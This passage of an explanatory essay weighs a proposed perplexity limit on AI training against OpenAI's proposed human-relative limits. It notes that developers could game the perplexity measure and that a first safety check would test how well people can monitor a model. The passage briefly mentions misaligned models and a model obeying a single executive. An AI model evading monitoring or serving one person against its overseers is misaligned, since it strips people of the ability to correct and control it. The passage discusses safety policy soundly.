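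A company could also game the limit. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman suggests that a developer could make a model's perplexity worse with little harm to the abilities the developer cares about. He adds that a company held back by the limit could keep improving its algorithms, then advance very quickly once the limit was lifted. He would prefer to cap computing power. Davidmanheim thinks perplexity is harder to game than most alternatives, but agrees that a limit on initial training alone would not be enough.

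The limits that OpenAI's leaders proposed eight days later, in *People must remain in control of the future*, are relative to human abilities. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news analysis, these limits could rise as confidence in safety improved and people became more capable. But perplexity doesn't measure how AI compares with people at tasks people value, such as running a company or designing a vaccine. Someone would have to work out how far ahead of people an AI with a given score is, and it's doubtful that there is a single answer, because current models are much better at some tasks than others.

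The proposal would still give every leading developer the same stopping point, which the present thresholds do not. The date of a stop would no longer depend on which company had written which threshold, and a company that stopped would not lose its place to a rival. OpenAI wants the first check to concern how well people can monitor a model, so the check would mainly address misalignment, and a model that takes orders from a single executive could still pass it.
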